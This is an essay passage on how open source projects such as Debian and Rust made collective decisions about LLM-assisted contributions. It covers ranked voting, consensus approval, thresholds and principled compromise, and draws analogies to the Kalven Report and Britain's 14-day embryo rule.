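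The pragmatic framing is therefore not neutral about values, but its values are tied to the work members share. A maintainer of the Rust compiler may reject Levsen's view of the climate and still be very good at the job, but would have little reason to do it without caring whether anyone understands the compiler. Reasons connected to the shared work have the best claim to bind people who came together to do it, although grave harm to outsiders can sometimes outweigh those reasons.

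### Founding commitments

Members can also appeal to their project's founding commitments. Such a commitment may be moral, but people who joined knowing about it can't complain that a colleague is imposing a private conviction on them.

In May, *Project-wide LLM policy* (clarfonthey, 2026) proposed a much stricter rule for all of Rust, which came to disallow almost any LLM use that affects the result. The text submitted to the Rust Project (2026) bases part of its argument on the code of conduct, which promises a friendly, safe and welcoming environment. clarfonthey takes this to mean that Rust is based on respect, which requires using only what people have given permission to use. AI companies ignored this requirement. In court documents about Meta's training data, employees described using pirated material as beyond their ethical threshold, but the company went ahead. clarfonthey concludes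 that unrestricted LLM use contradicts the principle on which Rust is based.

This argument does not require anyone to judge between two private moralities. It needs only a standard that members share, so clarfonthey's claim that ethics is subjective does not undermine it. Its weakness is that it extends a standard for how contributors treat each other to how their suppliers treat strangers. If the code of conduct prohibited tools from any company that had shown people disrespect, Rust could hardly stay on GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, clarfonthey also criticises.

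ahicks92, a blind former contributor, objected that "Rust is a programming language, not a social justice project" and asked why it didn't forbid contributors to drive cars. There is an answer to the question about cars, which is that nobody submits a car journey for review, whereas an LLM-written patch becomes part of Rust. But ahicks92 also described a friend with no coding knowledge who had used Claude to make the game *Civilization V* playable for blind people. The code of conduct promises to welcome people regardless of disability, so it can count against a ban as well as for one. clarfonthey would have exempted aids such as dictation software but not substantial LLM-written code. Another commenter, olivia-fl, supported the proposal because it didn't treat ethics as "somehow irrelevant to the practice of software-making".

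Debian's Social Contract, first adopted in 1997, is more specific. It promises that the system will remain entirely free software and never require a non-free component, and it names Debian's priorities as its users and free software. The table shows how people on different sides of the AI dispute could use these promises.

| Promise | Use in the dispute | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system will never require a non-free component | Against relying on proprietary LLMs | A patch written with Claude runs without Claude |
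| Debian will put its users and free software first | For AI, if it brings users faster fixes; against it, if companies ignore free licences | It doesn't rank the two priorities |
| Debian will not hide problems | For mandatory disclosure of AI use | The text is about bug reports |

These promises help to show which arguments Debian's developers have already agreed to take seriously, though they don't settle whether to ban AI. An argument about disregard for free licences has a basis in the Social Contract, but an argument about climate change does not. Developers could still adopt a position on the climate, but it would be a new commitment.

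The Social Contract came with guidelines on what counts as free software, which later became the basis of the Open Source Definition. Under one of them, a licence may not restrict the fields in which people use a program, such as business or genetic research. Programmers who disapproved of genetic research could still write open source software, but they could not use its licence to keep geneticists from running it. This rule is a founding commitment not to enforce certain moral views, and it looks like a precedent for permitting AI.

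The precedent concerns users, however, while a contribution rule governs what maintainers accept. *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies*, an essay against bans and extra scrutiny for AI-assisted work, lists first among its reasons the four freedoms to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, share copies, and share changed versions. Gentoo's ban leaves all four intact. Anyone may rewrite Gentoo with an LLM and publish the result, and Gentoo may decline to merge it, as with any other patch. A licence that barred AI companies from using a program would differ because it would restrict a field of use.

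In July 2026, Haskell developers disagreed about how much a policy should draw on a community's values. Moritz Angermann thought it should set only the minimum framework that people who disagree need to collaborate. He understood Tom to want policies that also reflect collective values and preferences. Tom accepted the minimum framework but thought it left room for a stated preference for handwritten code, because LLM use changes how members interact and what they produce. Tom would have argued for this even if LLMs did no environmental or social harm.

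Angermann asked whether a project should also state a preference for Linux if half its members strongly wanted everyone to develop on it. Tom thought it could, without banning other systems, if their view deserved consideration and respect. But he found Linux a poor comparison, because a contributor's operating system hardly shows in her work. He suggested that Angermann instead imagine comments written entirely in capital letters, which affect everyone who has to read them. The two developers therefore agreed on a principle but disagreed about what it allows, because people can't say what collaboration requires without some idea of what good collaboration is like. As a compromise, Tom suggested writing that "a large portion of the community" prefers human-written code, which is accurate and doesn't attribute that preference to everyone.

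People who want a stronger commitment can build a project around it from the start. In *Ethical Subcommons Starter Kit*, a lawyer's guide for software developers, Mitchell (2019) proposed that people who share an ethical concern create their own pool of open software. Free software activists began in much the same way, and Mitchell named ethical AI as a cause that could follow their example. A new project that forbids LLMs on moral grounds takes nothing from people who disagree, because they know its terms before they join, but an established project can't offer its existing members that choice.

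### Whether a project should speak on moral questions at all

A project may also take a stance without making a rule, as Codeberg did when it called LLMs incompatible with responsible free software. Universities have argued about such statements for decades. In 1967, during protests against the Vietnam War, the University of Chicago asked a committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. to advise on the university's role in political and social action.

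The Kalven Report concluded that a university should be the "home and sponsor of critics" and leave the criticism to individual teachers and students. A university exists for teaching and research, which need a wide diversity of opinion, and the committee saw no way for it to take a collective position without inhibiting members who disagree. The University of Chicago should therefore not denounce the war, though anyone there could. The committee made an exception when the university's own mission and its values of free inquiry were threatened, because the university was then obliged to resist. It also accepted that a university owns property and employs people, and that in exceptional cases the university might have to consider whether these activities conflict with paramount social values.

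Debian is a software project and doesn't exist to foster debate, so a collective statement does less damage to its purpose than it might do to a university's. Debian can also publish ballot results showing that some members disagreed. But a statement in a project's name still commits members who reject it, and they may have to explain it to employers and friends.

davidtwco's position is close to Kalven's. Although davidtwco didn't want Rust to take a stance on the ethics of AI, davidtwco did want it to be "clear and definitive" about the harm to the project and its maintainers. On this approach, Debian could condemn the crawlers that made its servers unreachable, and any free software project could object when companies ignore its licence. Codeberg's statement also falls within the exception if its members are right that LLMs threaten free software. Levsen's climate statement doesn't, at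 least if the exception covers only threats to Debian in particular. Levsen could answer that no project survives the collapse of an ecosystem, but that reasoning would let every institution speak on every grave danger, and little would remain of the general rule.

Critics of the Kalven Report argue that silence is seldom neutral. The University of Chicago made no statement about Sudan's policies, but in 2007, during the killings in Darfur, it cited the report when it refused to sell investments linked to Sudan's government. The legal scholar Brian Soucek argues that universities can't be neutral because their ordinary decisions express contested values. A project also expresses contested values when it accepts free subscriptions from AI companies or AI-written code. Neutrality can be a reason not to issue a statement about the AI industry, but a project that accepts the industry's gifts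 should be ready to defend that decision on its merits.

Uncertainty is another reason for silence. When someone asked the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, for a firmer stance against LLMs, it answered that many of the ethical issues are "not currently fully understood". A critic replied that the issues are visible and well understood, and the Conservancy doubted that anyone could fully understand something so complex in four years. But a group doesn't have to understand every issue to speak about one. Debian's administrators, for example, know what crawlers did to their servers and can say so without deciding whether a programmer wrongs an illustrator by using Claude.

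## How votes and consensus turn divided views into a decision

The same opinions can produce different rules depending on how a community makes decisions. Debian's developers disagreed about whether to ban AI-assisted work, permit it or take no position, and they voted on the question in August 2026. Rust's teams were divided in much the same way, but they don't decide policy by voting, so they negotiated until nearly everyone with a formal say had approved a text and nobody was blocking it.

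### Debian's eight options

Any Debian developer could put an option on the ballot with the support of five others, and the three-week discussion produced eight options. The table summarises the texts that Debian published and gives each option's result against "None of the above" and against option 5, the winner.

| Option | What it would do | Against "None of the above" | Against option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
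| 1 | Ban LLM-assisted contributions by adding a clause to the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2 | Allow them on conditions, including disclosure of substantial AI use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| 3 | Ask everyone to reject LLMs as far as practical, and require people to write their own messages | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| 4 | Accept AI-assisted work without endorsing it, and ask submitters to label it | 259–146 | 115–232 |
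| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit AI, and hold all work to existing standards | 281–126 | – |
| 6 | Encourage contributors to avoid AI where practical | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7 | Bar AI output from direct contributions but allow AI for research and analysis | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8 | Condemn LLM use on climate grounds without banning it | 225–176 | 154–244 |

The first number in each pair is how many voters preferred the option in that row. Debian (2026) counted 425 ballots, from about 41% of its 1,045 developers. The two numbers in a pair add up to less than 425 because voters could rank two options equally.

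### How Debian counts ranked ballots

Debian's constitution (2022) sets out the method for counting votes. Voters rank the options, and any they leave out tie for last place. The default option is "None of the above", which leaves things as they are. According to a note in the constitution, voters find the options they rank above the default acceptable and those they rank below it unacceptable.

An option must first reach a quorum, a minimum number of voters who rank it above the default. Debian sets this at three times half the square root of the number of developers:

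3 × √1,045 ÷ 2 ≈ 48.5

Each option therefore needed 49 such voters, and even the least popular, the ban in option 1, had 144. In closer contests, a quorum can mean that removing an option with no chance of winning changes which of the others wins. *Quorum in the Debian Voting System* shows this with an example of 53 ballots.

Next, an option must beat the default. A simple majority is enough for most decisions, but a change to the Social Contract needs three supporters for every opponent. Of the 401 people who ranked the ban either above or below the default, 301 would have had to rank it above. Instead, 257 ranked it below, so the ban would have failed even under a simple majority. Option 3 also lost to the default.

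The count then compares the surviving options two at a time. In each pair, the option that more voters ranked higher wins, regardless of where they ranked the others. Option 5 beat every rival. Its closest contest was with option 2, which it won by 203 votes to 148, with 74 voters having no preference between the two. An option that wins all its pairwise contests is called a Condorcet winner, after the mathematician who published the jury theorem.

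There isn't always a Condorcet winner. Suppose Chloe prefers a ban to a disclosure rule, and a disclosure rule to no rule. Dev prefers disclosure to no rule, and no rule to a ban. Emma most wants no rule, but she prefers a ban to disclosure because she thinks half-measures only create paperwork. Two of the three prefer a ban to disclosure, two prefer disclosure to no rule, and two prefer no rule to a ban. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. Debian breaks such cycles by disregarding the defeat with the fewest votes behind it, and repeats this if necessary. There was no cycle in August, and the pairwise results put the options in a single order: 5, 2, 6, 4, 8, 7, the default, 3, 1.

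Pairwise counting also stops similar options from splitting the vote. Suppose 40 of 100 voters want a ban, 35 want AI with conditions and 25 want AI without conditions. If each person votes for only one option, the ban wins, even if the other 60 all consider it the worst. In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, a Debian voter could not see why the proposers of options 2 and 4 had not merged their similar texts, but under Debian's method they lost nothing by keeping them separate.

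However, the ballot takes a long time to fill in, and that voter called it "convoluted and complicated". One guide to the ballot, *Debian General Resolution* (2026), compared the eight texts on 13 points and warned that its makers had used AI and that it might contain errors.

### Why a majority depends on the alternatives

Voters preferred the climate statement in option 8 to the default of adopting nothing, by 225 to 176, but they preferred option 5 to option 8, by 244 to 154. The bar on AI output in option 7 likewise beat the default by 213 to 192 and lost to option 5 by 251 to 139. These results don't conflict, because a person can think a statement is better than no statement and still prefer a different one. At least 81 voters must have ranked both option 5 and option 8 above the default, since the 281 who ranked option 5 above it and the 225 who ranked option 8 above it add up to 81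 more than the number of ballots.

Whether a majority supports a policy therefore depends on the alternative. Journalists could have reported opposite conclusions about the same people's views, depending on which proposal was put to a vote. With everyone's preferences unchanged, Debian would have barred AI output by 21 votes if option 7 had been the only proposal, and rejected a ban by 113 if the only proposal had been option 1.

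These are guesses about votes that were never held. If there had been only one proposal, some voters might have rejected it in the hope of a better one later. A vote for "None of the above" is also ambiguous, because the voter could want either no policy or a stricter one.

Whoever writes the options has a lot of power over the result. Debian limits this power by making it easy to add an option, so a developer who disliked all eight texts needed only five allies to offer a ninth. Codeberg's members voted for or against the new terms of use, so the result doesn't show whether they would have preferred storage quotas.

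### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

Voters who agree on a rule may have no reason in common. Suppose Ana, Farid and Grace agree that their project should ban LLMs if at least one of three objections is sound. Each accepts a different objection, so all three support a ban.

| Member | Training without consent is a decisive objection | Climate harm is a decisive objection | Loss of learning is a decisive objection | Ban LLMs |
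|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Farid | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grace | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | No, 2–1 | Yes, 3–0 |

If the members vote directly on the ban, it passes unanimously. If they vote on each objection and then apply their agreed test, the ban fails because a majority has rejected every objection. Each member is consistent, but the group's majority opinions contradict one another.

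The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this kind of problem the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where several judges decide a case together. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that when claims are logically connected, as these are, any voting method that meets three modest conditions will sometimes produce an incomplete or inconsistent group position. The method must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle every claim by the same rule, based only on members' opinions of that claim.

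A project must therefore choose between voting on the conclusion and voting on the reasons. Voting on the conclusion gives Ana, Farid and Grace the ban they all want, but they want it for different reasons, as Ana and Ben did with their disclosure rule. If someone offered a model trained only on licensed work and run on clean electricity, only Grace would still want the ban.

If the project votes on each reason separately, it gets a position it can explain, but possibly one that nobody wants. An objection to LLMs needs a factual claim, a moral principle, a judgement about weight and a link to the user. If each of four members rejects a different part, every part passes by three votes to one, and the project adopts a ban that all four oppose. Members who foresee this have a motive to misreport their views on the parts. Voting on the conclusion is usually safer for a rule that people must live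 with, provided that nobody later claims to know why the project adopted it.

Debian's voters chose between whole texts. Matthias Geiger argued for option 1 on grounds of copyright, quality, community and ethics, and the 144 people who ranked it above the default may have accepted all four grounds or only one. The results for options 6 and 8 show more about voters' reasons because the two options give nearly identical practical advice. Both encourage contributors to avoid the technology "where practical" and to prefer human authorship. Option 6 cites ethical, legal, technical and social concerns, whereas option 8 treats climate damage as a deal-breaker. In the vote, 276 people ranked option 6 above the default and 225 ranked option 8 above it, and option 6 beat option 8 by 225 to 155.

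Option 8 probably lost some support among people who were willing to discourage AI because of its climate argument. The comparison with option 6 isn't perfect, since option 6 also advised contributors to protect confidential information and had a milder tone. But it is a reason not to treat the 225 votes as a count of developers who share Levsen's view of the climate. Some may have wanted Debian to discourage LLMs and cared little which argument it gave.

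### Rust's five-team approval

In the Rust Project, a policy needs the consent of the teams it affects. According to Rust Project documentation, a team member starts the process with a bot called rfcbot, which creates a checkbox for each person whose approval counts. On the language team, all but two members must tick their boxes, as described in the forum post *Fortifying the process against feature bloat*. A ten-day final comment period follows, and if anyone on the team files a formal concern during it, the proposal goes back a stage.

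Members had spent over a month trying to agree on a policy for all of Rust by the time Nelson posted the draft, after those 3,000 chat messages. They had made so little progress that the draft covered only the main repository, and even this required several teams to approve one text. In late May, clarfonthey went through the approval checkboxes in jyn514's proposal. There were 32, belonging to 30 people across four teams. The documentation tool's team had approved unanimously, and the compiler and types teams had approvals from all but two of their members. The library team was one approval short, and a concern was still unresolved. Moderators had just locked the discussion for a day because it was too heated.

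By early August, five teams had ratified the policy: compiler, library, types, documentation tool and bootstrap, which looks after the build system. Nelson described the 30-person approval as a "nightmare" and the result as a policy that "everyone kinda dislikes".

The power to block gave members a reason to improve the text. The first draft banned nearly all LLM-written code, and jackh726, a compiler team member, wasn't comfortable letting that pass without a formal concern. jackh726 proposed allowing such code if a reviewer had agreed to it in advance, the author and reviewer both checked it thoroughly, and it was not critical. The final policy includes all three conditions. Reviewers who object to LLMs don't have to look at the code, so the compromise also addresses part of their side's complaint. At Debian, a developer who disliked an option could propose a rival text but had much less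 power to change the original.

A project learns less about what its members think from consensus than from a vote. In jyn514's discussion, clarfonthey asserted that a majority vote would have banned all LLM use, while nikomatsakis worried that a handful of loud voices were setting the direction. Neither could prove it because Rust never counted its members' views. Approvals at Rust are public, and some members told Nelson privately what they hadn't said in the discussion. Debian keeps individual votes secret, which Hertzog (2026) considered a good thing in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*.

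Approval by 30 people doesn't mean that contributors agree. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, the forum thread about the decision, a contributor with more than 100 changes to the repository called the treatment of LLM-assisted work "extremely patronizing". Another participant replied that people who wanted nothing to do with LLMs weren't celebrating either.

### Rough consensus

If everyone must agree, one stubborn person can block any decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, tries to avoid both this problem and majority rule. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes its method, called rough consensus.

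The chair of a working group asks whether anyone can't live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. The chair then asks whether the group has dealt with the objections. The group must consider each one seriously, but it needn't change the proposal if it has a good answer. A chair may also ask people to hum for or against an idea to gauge the mood of the room, partly because nobody can count hums. The hum helps the chair decide where to start the discussion, and the chair should not use it to end the discussion.

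Under rough consensus, the number of people on each side matters little. Suppose 100 participants support a protocol and five object that it will overload networks. If nobody answers the objection, there is no rough consensus. Now suppose five experts have answered an objection, and the objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat it. If the recruits have nothing to add, the chair may declare rough consensus against them. This protects a minority with a good argument and stops people from winning by bringing in supporters. An open mailing list needs such protection more than Debian does, because Debian knows who its voters are.

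Resnick also warns against agreements that only look like consensus. Members may trade concessions they don't believe in, or give up because they are tired of arguing. Nelson asked Rust's members, much as an IETF chair would, whether they could live with the disruption the policy might cause. But after thousands of messages, it is hard to know which members thought the group had answered their objections and which had given up from exhaustion.

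Rough consensus suits engineering better than ethics. When someone objects that a protocol will overload a network, engineers can test the claim, and the chair can use technical judgement to decide whether the reply is adequate. If the objection is that an author has a right to refuse the use of her work in training, nobody can test it, and a chair who rules that the group has answered it is making a moral judgement that technical experience does not qualify the chair to make. The chair can still check that people have replied to the strongest version of the objection, which a vote does not guarantee. A project could discuss a moral question in this way and then vote.

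### How high thresholds protect the status quo

Requiring consensus or a supermajority makes change harder, which helps whoever prefers things as they are. The Rust draft required every team that ratified the policy to approve major amendments, with no outstanding concerns. The compiler team's tmandry objected, fearing that this "effectively cements a bias for inaction". The adopted policy kept the clause but provides other ways to dissolve the policy.

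The side this bias favors can change. Until August, Rust had no public rule on LLMs, and Nelson summed up its practice as "anything goes, as long as it's not obviously horrible". The lack of consensus therefore favored people who wanted to use AI freely. Now that Rust has a restrictive policy, a single unresolved concern can obstruct an attempt to relax it.

Debian's figures show how much a threshold can matter. The table applies the same requirement to all eight options, on the assumption that nobody would have voted differently.

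| Required majority over the default | Options that meet it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Option 5 wins |
| 2:1 | 5, 6 | Option 5 wins |
| 3:1 | None | Debian adopts nothing |

Even Option 5, which takes no side, had only 2.23 supporters for every opponent, so it would have failed a 3:1 test. Debian had no general rule against AI before the vote, so in practice a deadlock would have left contributors free to use it.

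### Whether moral questions deserve a higher threshold

A community can reasonably require more than a bare majority on moral questions, because a member who loses such a vote may have to follow a rule she considers unjust or leave. Narrow results are also unstable. Option 7 would have lost if 11 of the 213 people who preferred it to the default had changed sides, and a project that reversed its ethics every year would exhaust its members. A statement made in everyone's name needs particularly broad support. The 225 voters who ranked the climate statement above the default were a majority of those who voted, but only about 22% of Debian's developers.

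The main argument against requiring a supermajority is that it treats voters unequally. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. A 3:1 requirement gives each opponent of change as much influence as three supporters. People who think the status quo is gravely wrong have good reason to resent this. In June 1864 the US House of Representatives voted 93 to 65 for a constitutional amendment to abolish slavery. The amendment failed because it needed two-thirds, and the House did not pass it until January 1865.

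The usual defence of the status quo is also weaker for a new technology, because a threshold that protects existing practice is easier to justify when members worked out that practice as a compromise. Debian's developers never chose to allow LLMs. Some contributors started using them, and permission became the default without a vote.

Somebody would also have to decide which questions are moral. Supporters might base a ban on copyright or on the duty to respect authors, and opponents could call their position moral because a ban might exclude disabled contributors. At Debian, the threshold depends on which document a proposal changes, so drafters can partly choose the threshold. Geiger's option 1 needed a 3:1 majority because it amended the Social Contract, although it relied on good faith for enforcement. Ian Jackson's option 3 called for "swift and proportionate disciplinary action" against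 violators but needed only a simple majority because it supplemented the codes of conduct.

It makes more sense to set the voting threshold by what a decision does than by whether its subject is moral. A high threshold is easiest to defend for stances, because if a statement about LLMs and the climate fails, members can still condemn LLMs in their own names. It is harder to defend for a rule that protects reviewers, who would go on bearing the burden if the rule failed.

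There is also a case for a high threshold when a decision will be hard to undo. *Programming and GR 2026 002* notes that Debian deliberately makes changes to the Social Contract difficult to reverse. If option 1 had passed, just over a quarter of voters could have kept the ban in place even if someone had built a model that met every objection to today's LLMs. A rule that members can repeal by simple majority needs less protection, because the losing side can try again.

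### What a fair procedure can confer

A fair procedure gives the losing side reasons to accept a decision it considers wrong. Developers who opposed option 5 could propose alternatives, argue for them and rank all the options. Debian publishes the anonymous ballots so that anyone can recount them, and voters can check that theirs are included. Developers who use LLMs can now cite the vote if a colleague says that Debian forbids it, and those who want a ban can't fairly claim that a clique imposed the policy.

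The vote does not show that using LLMs is morally acceptable. Option 5 includes no position on that question, and most voters with a preference between the climate statement and silence chose the statement. The vote also does not show what the other 620 developers think. However carefully the project counts the votes, some members will still judge the outcome by their moral convictions, as people did in the studies of court rulings.

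The losing side has only modest obligations. Debian's constitution doesn't oblige anyone to do work for the project, but it forbids members from actively working against decisions properly made under its rules. A developer who considers LLMs a disaster for the climate can decline to review a patch written with one, but she may not sabotage it.

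## How a position can leave room for dissent

Two positions can win by the same margin, after equally fair procedures, and leave the losers in very different situations. Debian developers who wanted a ban lost the vote, but under the winning text they have to do little more than tolerate their colleagues' use of AI. If option 1 had won, developers who rely on LLMs would have had to change how they work or stop contributing.

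### From silence to a ban

The table lists six kinds of position in order of how much they require of a member who wants to use AI. The examples come from the texts on Debian's published ballot.

| Position | Example | What it asks of members who use AI | What it asks of members who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Debian before August 2026 | Nothing | To work with AI-assisted code that nobody has labelled |
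| Statement | Option 8's condemnation of LLM use | To belong to a project that condemns what they do | To accept that colleagues may ignore it |
| Request | Option 6's advice to avoid AI "where practical" | To consider working without it | To accept that colleagues may say no |
| Disclosure | Option 2's rule on substantial AI use | To label their work | To accept labelled work in the project |
| Local choice | Option 3's clause letting maintainers ban AI | To learn and follow each maintainer's rule | To accept AI in other people's packages |
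| General ban | Options 1 and 7 | To stop, or to leave | Very little |

The last column shows roughly the opposite pattern, so no position is the most tolerant for everyone. When Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft resolution in February 2026, the discussion mostly died down without a vote, according to *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*, a report by the Linux news site LWN. AI users lost nothing from the delay, while objectors went on reviewing patches without knowing which ones an LLM had written.

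A request can be hard for some people to refuse. Option 3 asked everyone who makes decisions within Debian to discourage LLM use as far as practical. An established developer could ignore that discouragement, but a newcomer might not feel free to when it comes from the person who decides whether to accept her work.

Disclosure rules differ in how much AI use they cover. Option 3 required developers to disclose any use of an LLM for Debian work, while option 2 covered only contributions that a tool had generated or significantly assisted. Option 4 made allowance for people who use automatic code completion without realising it relies on AI. Disclosure is voluntary under option 5, which won. Help Net Security pointed out that a maintainer reading a proposed change therefore still can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

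Option 7 was the milder of the two bans, since a developer could still have asked an LLM to analyse a bug before writing the fix herself. Neither ban applied to upstream software, the programs that Debian packages but does not write.

A single policy can combine several of these positions. Rust's contributors may use LLMs privately without telling anyone, but they must disclose machine translation and arrange LLM-written code in advance. They may not post LLM-written comments as their own. These rules cover only the five teams that ratified them, and the language team can set its own.

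### Why an opponent of the AI industry might vote to accept AI

Hertzog, a Debian developer since 1998, wrote that if he had a magic wand to make AI and LLMs disappear, he would use it. He doesn't believe their benefits currently outweigh the downsides of the AI race. If he were a legislator, he would forbid new data centres unless their builders also supplied enough renewable energy to run them. He would also make companies document their training material and forbid them to scrape websites for it.

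Nevertheless, he ranked options 2 and 4 first because they accepted AI-assisted work most clearly while acknowledging concerns about how companies build AI. Options 6 and 8, which discouraged LLMs without forbidding them, came next. Option 5 followed because it permitted AI but didn't acknowledge the concerns. He ranked all three options that would have put stricter limits on LLMs below "None of the above".

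Hertzog treated his opinion of the AI industry and Debian's rule on contributions as separate questions. He thought a statement by Debian would have a negligible effect on policymakers, but that a ban would do Debian real harm. Some members would probably stop contributing, and newcomers who had learned to program with LLMs would be harder to attract. He knew that other members might leave if Debian accepted AI, but hoped they could still keep LLMs out of "the small corner of Debian that they are in charge of".

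This reasoning is consistent, because a person can think that an industry does great harm and still think that a particular boycott would do more harm than good. But Hertzog considered only Debian's influence on policymakers, and Debian probably has more influence on other software projects. He also didn't get the local bans he hoped for, at least not explicitly. Option 6 would have confirmed that maintainers may refuse AI-assisted contributions. Option 5 has no such clause and rules out "special rules" for generative AI, so a contributor might cite it against a maintainer who rejects an AI-assisted patch. The maintainer could reply that Debian can't require her to do the work.

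### Protections on each side

The Rust Project's policy contains more detailed protections than any of the Debian options did. Some are for people who avoid LLMs. Teams may not adopt a process that only an LLM can carry out, and instructions for coding agents may summarise documentation written for people but not add to it. An LLM's review can't replace a person's. Automated reviewers must use separate, clearly marked accounts that anyone can block. These rules are partly meant to keep Rust from becoming "pay-to-play", with contributors needing a subscription to an AI product to keep up.

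There is also a safeguard against change that nobody has voted for. If LLMs created more than half of the changes merged in a six-week period, reviewers must stop merging LLM-created changes until at least ten days have passed and the share is back below half. The pause is meant to make members discuss whether they are still including people who choose not to use LLMs.

Other protections are for people who do use LLMs. Nelson stresses that nobody may harass a contributor for using an LLM, even if the policy bans that particular use. Reviewers also may not treat writing style as evidence of LLM use. People who speak English as a second language, neurodivergent people, and people who explain too much are the most likely to be accused of writing like an LLM. A suspicious reviewer should therefore tell the moderators privately instead of accusing the author in public.

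Reviewers are also protected, since they do not have to look at LLM-created changes unless they volunteer. This protection can conflict with a contributor's permission to submit such changes. Suppose Ben wants to use an LLM to improve a tool that only Ana and two colleagues know well enough to review. Under Rust's rules, he must find a willing reviewer before he submits the change, and all three say no. Nobody has broken a rule or treated him badly, but he cannot use his permission. He could write the change by hand, although a contributor who depends on AI because of a disability might not be able to.

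If one of the colleagues agrees to review the change, Ana doesn't have to, but her right not to review LLM-written code doesn't keep such code out of the project. Once the change is part of Rust, she will have to read it whenever she works on that tool. If the willing colleague later leaves, she may have to maintain it as well.

Rust lets the reviewer refuse, which seems right. Making a volunteer spend her evening on work she considers wrong burdens her more than turning down a patch burdens its contributor, and with so few reviewers, no contributor could ever count on a review anyway. But Ana's right should cover only her own time. If she could also forbid her colleague to review Ben's change, she could impose a ban that Rust's teams declined to adopt.

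The conflict would be worse at Debian, where one person may be responsible for a whole package. If that person refuses an AI-assisted fix for a security hole, everyone who uses the package bears the risk. Debian lets developers upload urgent fixes to packages they don't maintain, so someone else could upload the fix. But option 3 would have required everyone to respect a maintainer's ban, with no stated exception for emergencies. Option 6 left such conflicts to Debian's "existing collaborative processes".

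### Compromise for practical reasons and on principle

During the February discussion, recorded in the email thread *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, Nussbaum urged developers to "agree to disagree on AI in general" and work out how to cooperate anyway. Sean Whitton, who later seconded options 3 and 7, agreed that it was time to try. But he noted that sceptics object to the way companies produce LLMs, so a policy that ignored the technology would not address their concern.

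Philosophers have asked why people should seek such an agreement when each side thinks it is right. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, defines a moral compromise as accepting, because others disagree, a position that one considers morally worse than one's own. This differs from changing one's mind. If Ben persuades Ana that disclosure is better than a ban, she has corrected her view. If she still thinks a ban would be right but supports disclosure because Ben and others reject a ban, she has compromised.

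Someone who wants a ban might accept a compromise for purely practical reasons, because she lacks the votes or fears that the project would split. Rawls dismissed such an arrangement as a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps because it suits them for now. Zanetti (2011) asks whether we can realistically expect much more from politics in a divided society.

Other philosophers think disagreement can itself be a moral reason to compromise. Martin Benjamin argued in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) that people can compromise without losing their integrity, since they may also value living peacefully with others and recognise that the question is hard. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) that citizens owe each other terms both sides can accept, and so should accommodate their opponents' reasonable views where they can. On this view, a majority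 at Debian should make room for objectors even if it could easily outvote them and none of them would leave.

May disagrees. He imagines Jane, a politician who has just won a landslide and whose abortion policy is in fact the best. She could be wrong about it, but she could just as easily be wrong about a compromise. She can respect her opponents by answering their arguments and working with them on other issues, and include them by giving them a fair hearing. She can also share benefits and burdens fairly without finding a policy everyone accepts. A compromise always involves some moral loss, so May concludes that she should make one only for practical reasons.

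Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, argues that the policy that would be best if everyone agreed may not be best when they don't. Concern for inclusion, mutual respect or fair procedure may favour a policy between the opposing positions, and the disagreement is then part of the reason that policy is best. *What does morality require when we disagree?* reaches a similar conclusion by considering democratic votes. If people have a moral reason to accept a vote that went against them, disagreement must be able to change which position they should support, so there can also be a moral reason to compromise.

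In a volunteer project the two sides will usually give the same advice, because the risk that members will leave gives the others a practical reason to accommodate them. They would differ about dissenters who are too few for their departure to matter, or too attached to leave. Suppose three members out of 100 object to AI, have each contributed for 15 years, and will stay regardless. May's argument implies that the other 97 owe them a respectful hearing. Kappel's allows that the 97 might also owe them labels on AI-assisted patches, which seems right, since a label takes seconds to add and would let the three avoid work they object to. May could support labels too, but he would say the majority gave nothing up, because a policy that helps three people with so little effort was better in the first place.

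### Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research

The British government faced a harder disagreement in 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). It asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend, among other things, whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on human embryos. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017), opponents wanted to protect human life from fertilisation onwards. Supporters thought that an early embryo had little or no moral status, and wanted research to continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive.

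In 1984 the committee recommended allowing research until the 14th day after fertilisation, and Parliament put this limit into law in 1990. Supporters of research had to give up all experiments after that day, get a licence for each project, and show that they could not do the work without human embryos. Opponents gained the limit and the supervision, but had to live in a country where scientists could legally destroy embryos during the first two weeks.

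The 14-day limit seems to have been a compromise between the two sides of the public debate more than between the committee's own members. Three members refused to endorse embryo research at all. Warnock (1985) wrote in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that there was "no halfway" between limited research and none, so the committee recommended what most members thought right. The majority believed that an embryo younger than 14 days did not have the same value as a baby, so they conceded little by allowing research on one. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* describes a common view that an embryo gains moral status gradually as it develops. People who hold this view could also regard a limit of about two weeks as correct.

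Warnock wanted a clear line because a law has to be definite and consistent, even though moral opinion can be confused and contradictory, and it has to apply equally to people who reject its ethical basis. The committee considered the fifth day, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, and the 11th, when it finishes. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, proposed the 14th, which is about when a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

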